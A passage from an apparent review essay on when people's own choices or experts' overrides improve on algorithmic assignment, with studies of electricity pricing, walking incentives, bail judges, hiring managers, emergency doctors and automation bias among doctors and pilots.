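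T = (average with choice − average when kept out) / share that joined

N = (average when put in − average with choice) / share that declined

Across the whole sample, free choice produced 180.6 yen more per household than keeping everyone out, or about 486 yen for each of the 37% of households that joined. Putting everyone in produced only 120.7 yen more than keeping everyone out. That is 59.9 yen less than free choice, which implies a loss of about 95 yen for each of the 63% that declined if they were put in. These averages suggest that households sorted themselves usefully, but the 59.9-yen difference is small enough to be due to chance.

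Estimating T and N this way assumes that the programme has the same effect on a household whether or not the household chose it. A statistical test found no evidence against this assumption in the Japanese data. The comparison of policies does not depend on the assumption, because it uses the average result under each form of assignment.

### Welfare under each policy

The researchers then sorted the households with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about each one. The tree used five facts: peak-time electricity use relative to the hours before, peak-time use relative to the hours after, income, the number of people usually at home on weekdays, and how capable the household felt of saving energy. One version had two possible outcomes, putting a household in the programme or keeping it out, and the other added a third, letting the household choose.

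| Policy | Welfare gain per household (yen) | Standard error | Share in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone out | 0 | n/a | 0% |
| Everyone in | 120.7 | 98.8 | 100% |
| Everyone chooses | 180.6 | 112.1 | 37.2% |
| Tree assigns in or out | 186.4 | 66.9 | 52.4% |
| Tree assigns in, out or free choice | 477.0 | 87.2 | 48.8% |

Free choice for everyone and assignment by the tree produced almost the same gain. Combining them, with 31.4% of households put in the programme, 23.9% kept out and 44.7% allowed to choose, more than doubled that gain. This suggests that households' choices and the data each contained information the other lacked. The combined policy put slightly fewer households in the programme than the tree did alone, so the improvement came from including different households rather than more of them.

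A flexible tree can easily look better than it is because it picks whatever grouping happened to work in one sample. Ida and colleagues corrected for this by judging the policies on artificial test data built from the experiment. In simulations, a naive estimate exaggerated the combined policy's advantage over enrolling everyone by 573 yen, while their method was off by 8 yen. The remaining gain is modest, at less than five dollars per household, and it was measured among volunteers in a single week.

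### Why free choice suited some households

The effects on takers and non-takers show why the tree sorted households as it did.

| Group, as sorted by the tree | Effect on takers (yen) | Effect on non-takers (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | +2,203 | −742 |
| Put in the programme | −187 | +600 |
| Kept out | −738 | −69 |

In the group free to choose, the households that would join saved enough to justify the cost, and those that would decline were right to do so from society's point of view. Both estimates are clearly different from zero.

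Households in the second group seem to have sorted themselves the wrong way round. Including those that would have declined produced a gain of 600 yen each, which would have been lost by letting them choose. In the third group, households that would have joined would not have saved enough to cover the running cost, though this estimate is uncertain, ranging from a loss of 1,795 yen to a gain of 319 yen. Households in this group had higher incomes than the others, more people at home on weekdays and less confidence that they could save energy. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered, if any.

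These figures measure benefit to society, whereas the points for treatments A, B and C measure benefit to the patient. A household that joins for an easy rebate is not making a mistake by its own standards. In medicine, a patient's choice can also conflict with other people's interests, for instance if one treatment requires a hospital bed when beds are scarce.

### Choices that benefit the chooser at others' expense

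Sometimes people's own interests lead them to the right choice without any special design. In *Selection on Welfare Gains*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka offered customers an electricity plan whose price varied over time. The customers who responded most to prices, and whose participation therefore did the most good, were more likely to sign up. Someone who can run the washing machine at night has a reason to choose such a plan, and the power system benefits too.

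In other cases people have a reason to hide what they know. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, studied a programme that paid adults in urban India with diabetes, high blood pressure or early signs of them to walk more. A target of 14,000 steps a day suits a keen walker, while a less active person may do better with 10,000. But if both targets earn the same payment, the keen walker has a reason to choose the easier one. Asking people how much they walk would not help, because active people could understate it to get a lower target (BFI, *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, 2025).

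Dizon-Ross and Zucker dealt with this by paying more for harder targets. Their menu offered 16 rupees for each day with 10,000 steps, 18 for 12,000 and 20 for 14,000. Only 10% of the least active tenth of participants picked the highest target, compared with over 60% of the most active tenth. According to BFI, a fixed target of 12,000 steps added 528 steps a day over wearing a pedometer alone, and the menu added another 420. Average payments hardly changed.

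The experiment also compared free choice with assignment by an algorithm. For one group, the algorithm set a target based on about six days of pedometer readings, and participants earned 20 rupees for meeting it. In the 2023 draft, this group walked 463 steps a day more than those with the fixed target, and participants who chose from the menu walked 414 more. That difference is well within chance. An algorithm that used only facts such as age, sex and health measurements did significantly worse than choice. The choice therefore provided about as much useful information as the pedometer readings, without anyone having to collect data. Dizon-Ross and Zucker add that people can manipulate the data an algorithm uses, although they saw little of this in the experiment.

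A menu that paid 20 rupees for every target added only 98 steps compared with the fixed target. This fits the idea that the prices mattered, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The same caution applies to a group that got the priced menu and a suggestion of which contract would make them walk the most. They walked only 80 steps more than the fixed-target group, and moderately and very active people became less likely to pick the suggested contract.

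### People who misjudge their own gain

Self-selection can also fail when nobody has a reason to hide anything. In *One Size Fits All?*, Bašić, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) paid 1,933 German high-school students to count the ones in tables of zeros and ones for 20 minutes. The students worked for a flat €6.50, for €0.06 per table, or in a contest that paid €0.08 per table to the better of two students and €0.04 to the other. The researchers randomly assigned a scheme to about half of the students and let the rest choose.

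Students who chose their pay scheme did no better overall than those who got one by chance, solving 121.8 tables on average compared with 122.7. Faster students tended to pick the contest and slower ones the flat fee, so their choices did reveal something about them, but that information did not raise output. Students who chose the flat fee solved about 17 fewer tables than those who got it by chance, and only about half of that gap came from differences between the students. The rest seems to come from being able to choose a scheme that pays the same for less work.

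Bašić and colleagues then trained an algorithm on the students with assigned schemes and used it to predict how the others would have done under each scheme. Averaged over output, earnings and the students' own benefit, about 58% of choices fell short of the predicted best. Choosing at random among the three schemes would miss the best one about 67% of the time, so the students did only somewhat better than chance.

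That figure probably makes the students look worse than they were. The researchers compared what each student achieved with the highest prediction for any scheme, so a student who had a bad day could appear to have chosen badly. They also never tested the algorithm's assignments on real students. Which scheme is best also depends on the goal. The flat fee maximised output for only 20% of the students who chose it, but it maximised their own benefit, meaning pay minus the strain they reported, for 42%. Some of them may have understood the offer and wanted an easy 20 minutes.

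*The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes* used a machine-learning algorithm to assign pay schemes to workers. The workers performed significantly better than under the single best scheme for everyone. The study did not compare this with letting workers choose, so it shows that personal data can be useful but not that choice is worse.

In *Who Chooses and Who Benefits?*, Campos, Bruhn and colleagues (2026) studied a public school system in which families have to apply for a place at certain schools. These schools improved pupils' achievement, but the pupils who stood to gain most were less likely to apply. A planner who treated applications as a sign of who would benefit would therefore have tended to choose pupils who gained less. In simulations, better information and cheaper travel helped only a little, while changing the rule that families had to opt in helped much more.

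A family that does not apply may have underestimated the school or found the application too much trouble. Similarly, if asking for treatment B means a second appointment and a form, some patients who mind fatigue will stay on A, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that they do not mind it.

### When choosing changes the result

All these comparisons become harder if choosing changes how well an option works. *Should Individuals Choose Their Own Incentives?* (2023) tested this with payments for daily meditation. In theory, people who know how difficult and how beneficial meditation is for them should meditate more if they can pick their own payment scheme, but in the experiment, choice reduced adherence. The researchers concluded that people had not picked badly, and that having a choice might itself have discouraged them. Dizon-Ross and Zucker think that one of the two schemes, which paid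 only for meditating three days in a row, may instead have been too complicated for people to tell which scheme suited them. Their own study used simpler step targets, and they found no sign that having a choice affected walking except through the target people picked.

A hospital could test whether patients' choices carry information the model lacks by randomly dividing willing patients into three groups, with one receiving A, one receiving B and one choosing between them. Medical statisticians call this a doubly randomised preference trial. It would have to record how much fatigue bothered each patient as well as who recovered, because a trial that measured only recovery would be designed in a way that made giving everyone A look best.

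Most hospitals have only records of past patients, many of whom chose their own treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends Ida and colleagues' rule to such data. It compares policies by the worst result that the data cannot rule out, and it includes free choice among those policies, which makes compulsory treatment harder to justify. With weak records, the hospital would let patients keep choosing between A and B until it had solid evidence that assigning one of them worked better.

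## Do experts who override a model improve on it?

Experts often have information that a model lacks. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so any sensible person would disregard its prediction.

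Meehl also compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula weighs them. In nearly all of about 20 studies, on outcomes such as success in training or breaking parole, the formula did at least as well as the experts. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, point out that experts remain central to most high-stakes predictions despite decades of similar results. One explanation they offer is that experts often have information missing from the data, as the professor's doctor did.

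In several field studies, experts who could see a model's advice and override it did worse than the model alone.

### Rare exceptions and false alarms

This can happen even when the exceptions are real. Suppose a formula predicts a yes-or-no outcome in 1,000 cases. It is wrong in 20 of them because of something like a broken leg, and right in 80% of the other 980, or 784 cases.

An expert who can override the formula spots 18 of the 20 broken legs but also mistakenly sees one in 5% of the ordinary cases (49 cases). The formula was right in about 39 of those 49 and wrong in about 10. The overrides therefore correct 28 predictions and spoil 39, leaving 773 correct, compared with 784 for the formula alone.

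Let b be the share of cases with a broken leg, h the share of these that the expert spots, f the share of ordinary cases in which the expert wrongly sees one, and r the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases. Overrides improve the results if

b × h > (1 − b) × f × (2r − 1)

The last term is 2r − 1 because a false alarm makes a correct prediction wrong with probability r and corrects a wrong one by luck with probability 1 − r. In the example, f must be below about 3%. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the same point in *Science* in 1989, writing that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

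If the formula is right in only 60% of ordinary cases, the expert can raise false alarms in about 9% of them without doing worse than the formula. If it is right less than half the time, even careless overrides help. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove bad judgement. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of computerized medication alerts, depending on the study. If most of the alerts were pointless, the doctors were right to ignore them.

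*Learning from Disagreement* argues that developers should train medical AI on overrides, because each one records what a specialist preferred in a particular case. But that preference can be mistaken, and checking it requires data on patient outcomes.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was expensive for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training.

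The firms bought an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whoever they liked. Because locations introduced the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided this count by the maximum possible given the applicants and vacancies, and the resulting exception rate averaged 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers who stayed for about 6% less time, whereas managers who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers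 if they made them only when they knew something useful.

To check whether some managers had faced a weak batch of green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance.

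Another possibility is that the green applicants turned the job down. The researchers had no data on job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had refused would look like an exception. But the pattern held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers also did not seem to be choosing faster workers at the expense of those who would stay longer. Output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of workers, was no better under managers who made more exceptions.

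The managers chose how often to make exceptions, so this was not an experiment. They also rarely worked with the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled or team-based jobs.

### The missing outcomes in bail decisions

A hiring manager never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a bail judge never learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way to estimate these missing outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025).

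One study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more defendants are free. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

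Suppose such a judge has 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 12 missed court or were arrested again. The judge jailed the other 10 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's rate would be 15% (12 out of 80) if none of them had missed court or been arrested again, and 27.5% (22 out of 80) if all of them had, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues worked out these extremes for the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

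They narrowed this down with the decisions of other judges. A defendant's judge depended on who was on shift, which was close to random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Among defendants with low scores, some judges released 80% and others 90% or more. Suppose judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct in 16% of those cases, and judges who released 90% saw it in 17.5%. Extending that trend to 100% gives 19%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as the algorithm would. The judge in the example, at 20%, did slightly worse than that estimate.

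Across the real judges, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, without increasing the number of defendants released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

### What set the better judges apart

Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, which was the one clear difference in background between them and the others. They did not have more experience, and they were similar in age, sex, race and politics. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper.

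The better judges differed from the others in using facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

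The explanation is less certain than the main result, because it rests on comparisons between small groups of judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence suggestive for this reason. The main result assumes that judges should consider only misconduct. The law in this city requires this, and the findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Sentencing is harder to assess this way because a judge may have several legitimate aims. *Man and machine* reports that a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race all predict when judges depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, but that alone does not show which departures were mistakes.

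Public pressure does not seem to make judges better at choosing when to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

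### A test for information outside the data

An expert can have useful information and still do worse than a model. A doctor, for example, may notice things the model has no data on but weigh the ordinary facts badly. Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the model's would not reveal this extra information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that can detect it.

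The idea is to take cases that look identical to the model and check whether the expert's judgements still predict what happens. Let X be the facts that the model uses, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond X, then Y and Ŷ are independent given X. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical X.
2. Count how many of the expert's predictions were wrong.
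3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two predictions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real predictions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert probably knew something that X leaves out.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or had to come back within that time.

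| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in danger who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors rank last if judged only by accuracy. They sent home very few of the patients who could safely have left, though they missed almost nobody in danger. A simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught nearly as many patients in danger with fewer admissions.

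But the doctors passed the test easily. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to be in danger. The doctors had admitted the patient in danger in 42 of these 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

Some of this knowledge may be ordinary. The researchers mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score. A hospital could ask every patient about them and add the answer to the score. Passing the test therefore shows that the model lacks useful information, but that information may be easy to collect.

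The test also becomes harder to run as the model uses more facts, because few cases then match on all of them. Even with nine facts, a sample of 2,893 patients split into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues instead grouped patients whom a family of simple models could not usefully tell apart. This gave seven groups, few enough for a hospital to decide which ones would benefit from adding a doctor's opinion.

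*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) used the same approach on 500 chest X-rays. On average, radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But for the diagnosis of a partly collapsed lung, the analysis found a group of nearly 30% of patients whom the algorithms could not tell apart. At least two of the radiologists did better than the algorithms on this group. These radiologists were given only the X-ray, so they must have seen something in it that the algorithms missed.

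### College advisers at Georgia State University

The test assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. That was roughly true in the emergency departments, where a different specialist decided who needed an urgent procedure, but not in college advising, where the adviser's job is to change what happens to students.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University that ran from 2016. About half of 1,037 new students got intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk of falling behind. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher than the other students'. Ten other institutions tried the same programme without a significant benefit, which suggests that the software alone does not explain the result.

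One adviser learned that a student had a medical condition and could not walk far, so the adviser helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together. The student earned high grades that term. The researchers call such an action expertly targeted if it improves the outcome, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not see, and it helps this student more than it would help someone without the condition.

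Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes can never establish all of this, because two different explanations can fit exactly the same figures. For example, students whose advisers recommended a timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term. The recommendation may have helped them, or the students who asked for a timetable may already have been planning to return.

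The researchers could still check a weaker condition, that an adviser's actions predict results among students who look alike in the university's data. They adapted the swapping test and applied it to 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. Five kinds passed, and these made up 67% of the advisers' actions, so the paper estimates that two out of three actions were plausibly expert. This estimate is generous because it counts every action of a kind that passed, including any that were routine.

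Three of the five kinds were associated with worse results. The advisers may have done harm, but they may also have spotted students in trouble before the data showed it, just as people who see a doctor are sicker than people who do not. The advisers' notes support the second explanation, since they often mention money problems or personal circumstances missing from the university's records.

The researchers did not have the software's risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser had overridden it. Their study shows that advisers probably used private information, but not that they were right to override the software. *Human versus Machine* compared advisers with an algorithm more directly, in a national programme for high-achieving students from poorer families. The advisers were slightly better at predicting what kind of college each student would attend, and most of their advantage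 came from a subset of the students.

### People and models together

A person and a model show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for it in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 statistical review of 106 experiments. People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

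The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed more promise. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better to start with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The experiments, from 2020 to 2023, tested older models, but later reviews reach similar conclusions. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI generally helps people but that true complementarity is still rare. This is partly because people may follow bad advice, as in automation bias, or ignore good advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got software that suggested the most effective job programme for each unemployed person, but largely ignored it.

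Vaccaro and colleagues' finding suggests that experts will have less to add as models improve. The formula for overrides implies the same. If the model's accuracy in ordinary cases rises from 80% to 95%, the expert in the example has to keep false alarms below about 2% of those cases, instead of 3%, for overrides to improve overall accuracy.

How much less experts can add to a better model depends on why it is better. It may only make better use of the same facts, and so still lack information about a broken leg. The bail study suggests that such improvements can be small. The city's risk scores, calculated by adding up points, predicted misconduct nearly as well as a far more sophisticated machine-learning model. Replacing the scores with that model would probably not have removed the best judges' advantage, which seems to have come from other facts.

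A model can also improve by using more facts, which is a greater threat to the expert's role. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that mentioned things the scores ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. A model that could read the whole report would have had nearly all the information the best judges had. But the Georgia State student's medical condition came up in a conversation, so software could have used it only if someone had asked the student and recorded the answer.

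None of these studies compared the same experts with a series of increasingly strong models, so they cannot show how quickly the experts' contribution shrinks as models improve. They do show that an average can hide a useful minority of experts or cases. In the X-ray study, for instance, a hospital would gain little by having a radiologist overrule the algorithm on every patient, but might gain by asking one about the patients it could not tell apart.

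### A limited number of overrides

An organisation could also let experts override the model but limit how often. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how someone should use a fixed number of overrides. In their example, a caseworker assigns scarce places in transitional housing to homeless households, one place at a time. The default rule gives each place to the neediest household, but the caseworker can override it up to K times in T decisions, when another household would benefit more.

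The caseworker should use an override only if it does more good now than it would be expected to do later. Let V(t, k) be the total benefit that the caseworker can expect with t decisions and k overrides left. With t decisions left, including the current one, the gain from overriding must be at least

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

A caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use one only when the gain exceeds the value of having one more override for the remaining decisions. Suppose an override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 2 points in a quarter and 10 points in a quarter, for an average of 3 points. With two decisions and one override left, the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2, because waiting is worth 3 on average. With three decisions and one override left, waiting is worth 4.75. With three decisions and two overrides left, keeping the second override is worth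 only 1.25, so the caseworker should take a gain of 2.

Multiplying all the gains by ten would also multiply the thresholds by ten, so the caseworker would make the same choices. Those choices depend on the shape of the distribution of gains. If a few cases offer enormous gains, such as getting a family out of immediate danger, the caseworker should save overrides for them. The caseworker has less reason to wait if the gains are all fairly similar.

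Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. When places in a type of housing had just become free, caseworkers there moved more households into it against the usual pattern, as the model predicts. They also overrode the pattern more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. They may have been using up a limited allowance, but the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The caseworkers had no formal limit on overrides, and the researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past decisions.

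The model is little help in judging whether limiting overrides would improve poor judgement. It assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much good each override would do, so every override helps and a limit can only reduce the total benefit. In practice, housing places and managers' patience are limited, and the model shows how best to use overrides within those limits.

When experts make mistakes, the effect of a limit on overrides depends on whether they can tell their good reasons from their weak ones. The expert in the example with 1,000 cases made 67 overrides, 18 for real broken legs and 49 for imagined ones. With a limit of 20, an expert who was surest about the real ones and used the overrides on those first would raise the number of correct predictions from 773 to about 801, compared with the formula's 784. If the expert felt equally sure about all 67, only about five of the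 20 overrides would be for real broken legs, and the total would be about 781. That is better than with no limit, but the organisation would do better still by allowing no overrides.

Limiting everyone's overrides equally would also restrict the people whose overrides improve decisions. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but this would not have worked in the bail court, where good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. The court would have had to compare the judges' results instead. With an average of about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate that roughly one judge in ten beat the algorithm, but they could not reliably identify which ones.

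## How does the way advice is shown change what people decide?

The hiring managers and bail judges who overrode a model had already seen its advice. Advice can change how a person looks at a case even if they are free to reject it. The number of options on a screen, their order, and what happens if the person does nothing can also change decisions.

### Doctors who trusted wrong labels

Automation bias is hard to measure in a hospital because nobody may know at the time which advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used an invented disease and drug instead. They told 105 doctors that an AI had classified 60 fictitious patients by how well the drug would work, half as highly sensitive and half as less sensitive. The doctors saw the patients one at a time, chose whether to give each the drug, and immediately found out whether that patient recovered.

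The labels were uninformative, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In another experiment, with 118 different doctors, the labels were again uninformative and the drug had no effect, with 70% of patients recovering with or without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
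|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

An average doctor gave the drug that worked to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 14 in the other. A doctor who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from the doctor's own prescribing. To notice the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups using only patients who had received the drug.

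About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whether or not they got the useless drug, which should have cast doubt on the labels. But the doctors left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases to compare with the treated ones. Vinas and colleagues also point out that people tend to credit a treatment when they use it often and often see recoveries. A display comparing recovery rates with and without the drug might have helped, but the experiments did not test one.

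Doctors who liked AI in general, or who rated this AI as reliable, did not follow its labels noticeably more than other doctors did. A hospital therefore cannot assume that sceptical staff will catch the AI's errors.

The doctors knew nothing about the patients except the labels, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human colleague, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the AI. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public who were not told that the labels came from an AI, so people may be slow to give up any label, whatever its source.

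Doctors can also make less accurate diagnoses when the diagnosis a model suggests is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors trained in AI. Those who received error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. The trial compared only these two groups, so it does not show how either would have done without advice.

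Researchers had seen the same problem in aviation decades earlier. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which student volunteers did simulated cockpit tasks. When researchers had the computer prompt the students to do something wrong, the students made errors about 65% of the time, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompt.

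Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a child welfare hotline whose staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed the wrong one, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The paper also cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The hotline staff had other information about each family, whereas the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study had to work out from a series of outcomes that the labels were wrong.

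### A poor route between two storms

A person can also examine several options and still choose a bad one that the computer suggested. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a simulated flight because of bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

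On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The route looked clear only because the computer treated the weather forecast as certain, when the storms might have grown and merged. One of the ten pilots who had the sketching version chose this route, compared with three who had the request version and four who had the automatic version. With such small groups, even the difference between one and four could be due to chance.

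Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of those who had only the sketching tool. Several drew a western route and rejected it after seeing moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without asking whether the storms beside it were worse. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore concluded that the pilots had not blindly accepted the advice.

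The computer's suggestions were useful on another flight, from Oakland to Joliet. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south of a storm, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the flight and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the pilots with this version had not looked at the wind map. With the other two versions, 19 of the 20 pilots took the better northern route.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith and colleagues concluded from both groups' results that a recommendation early in someone's thinking affects how they assess the situation and the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

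One possible remedy is to let people form their own view before they see the advice. On the Oakland flight, the pilots could have sketched a route and then seen that the northern one was faster. On the Cheyenne flight, they would have assessed the storms themselves before the computer suggested flying between them. But this takes longer, and a pilot might stick to a poor first idea.

### One drug or two

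If people can be too easily swayed by a single recommendation, a designer might offer several. An influential study suggested that this could lead doctors to do nothing instead. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, mailed imaginary cases to family doctors in Ontario, and 287 replied. In one case, a patient with osteoarthritis, a joint disease, was about to see a surgeon. Some doctors could also prescribe a particular anti-inflammatory drug in the meantime, while the others could choose between two such drugs.

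With one drug available, 72% of the doctors prescribed it, but with two available, only 53% prescribed either, so the share who prescribed nothing rose from 28% to 47%. In standard theories of choice, an extra option can draw people away from the existing options, which here include prescribing nothing, but it cannot make any of them more popular.

Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that some doctors avoided the decision because they found it hard to choose between the drugs. They reported similar results among brain specialists deciding about surgery and legislators deciding about hospital closures. In a 1995 Stanford University News Service release, Redelmeier noted that doctors had 91 medicines to choose from for high blood pressure alone.

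*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 402 US doctors. Each doctor considered two imaginary cases and could either keep the existing plan or switch to an alternative. Doctors switched in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62% when they saw two or more.

One case was an updated version of the osteoarthritis case. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for another three days of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. When the doctor started to order it, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

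| Case | One alternative | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis, 1995 | 72% chose a drug | 53% chose a drug |
| Osteoarthritis, 2024 | 57.5% chose a drug | 67.8% chose a drug |
| Back pain, 2024 | 30.5% switched from the opioid | 56.4% switched from the opioid |

(Altinger and colleagues' paper gives the 1995 figures as 47% and 28%. Collins (2025), in *More Options, More Action*, quotes the original abstract, which has 72% and 53%. Collins is one of the paper's authors.)

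### Why the two studies disagree

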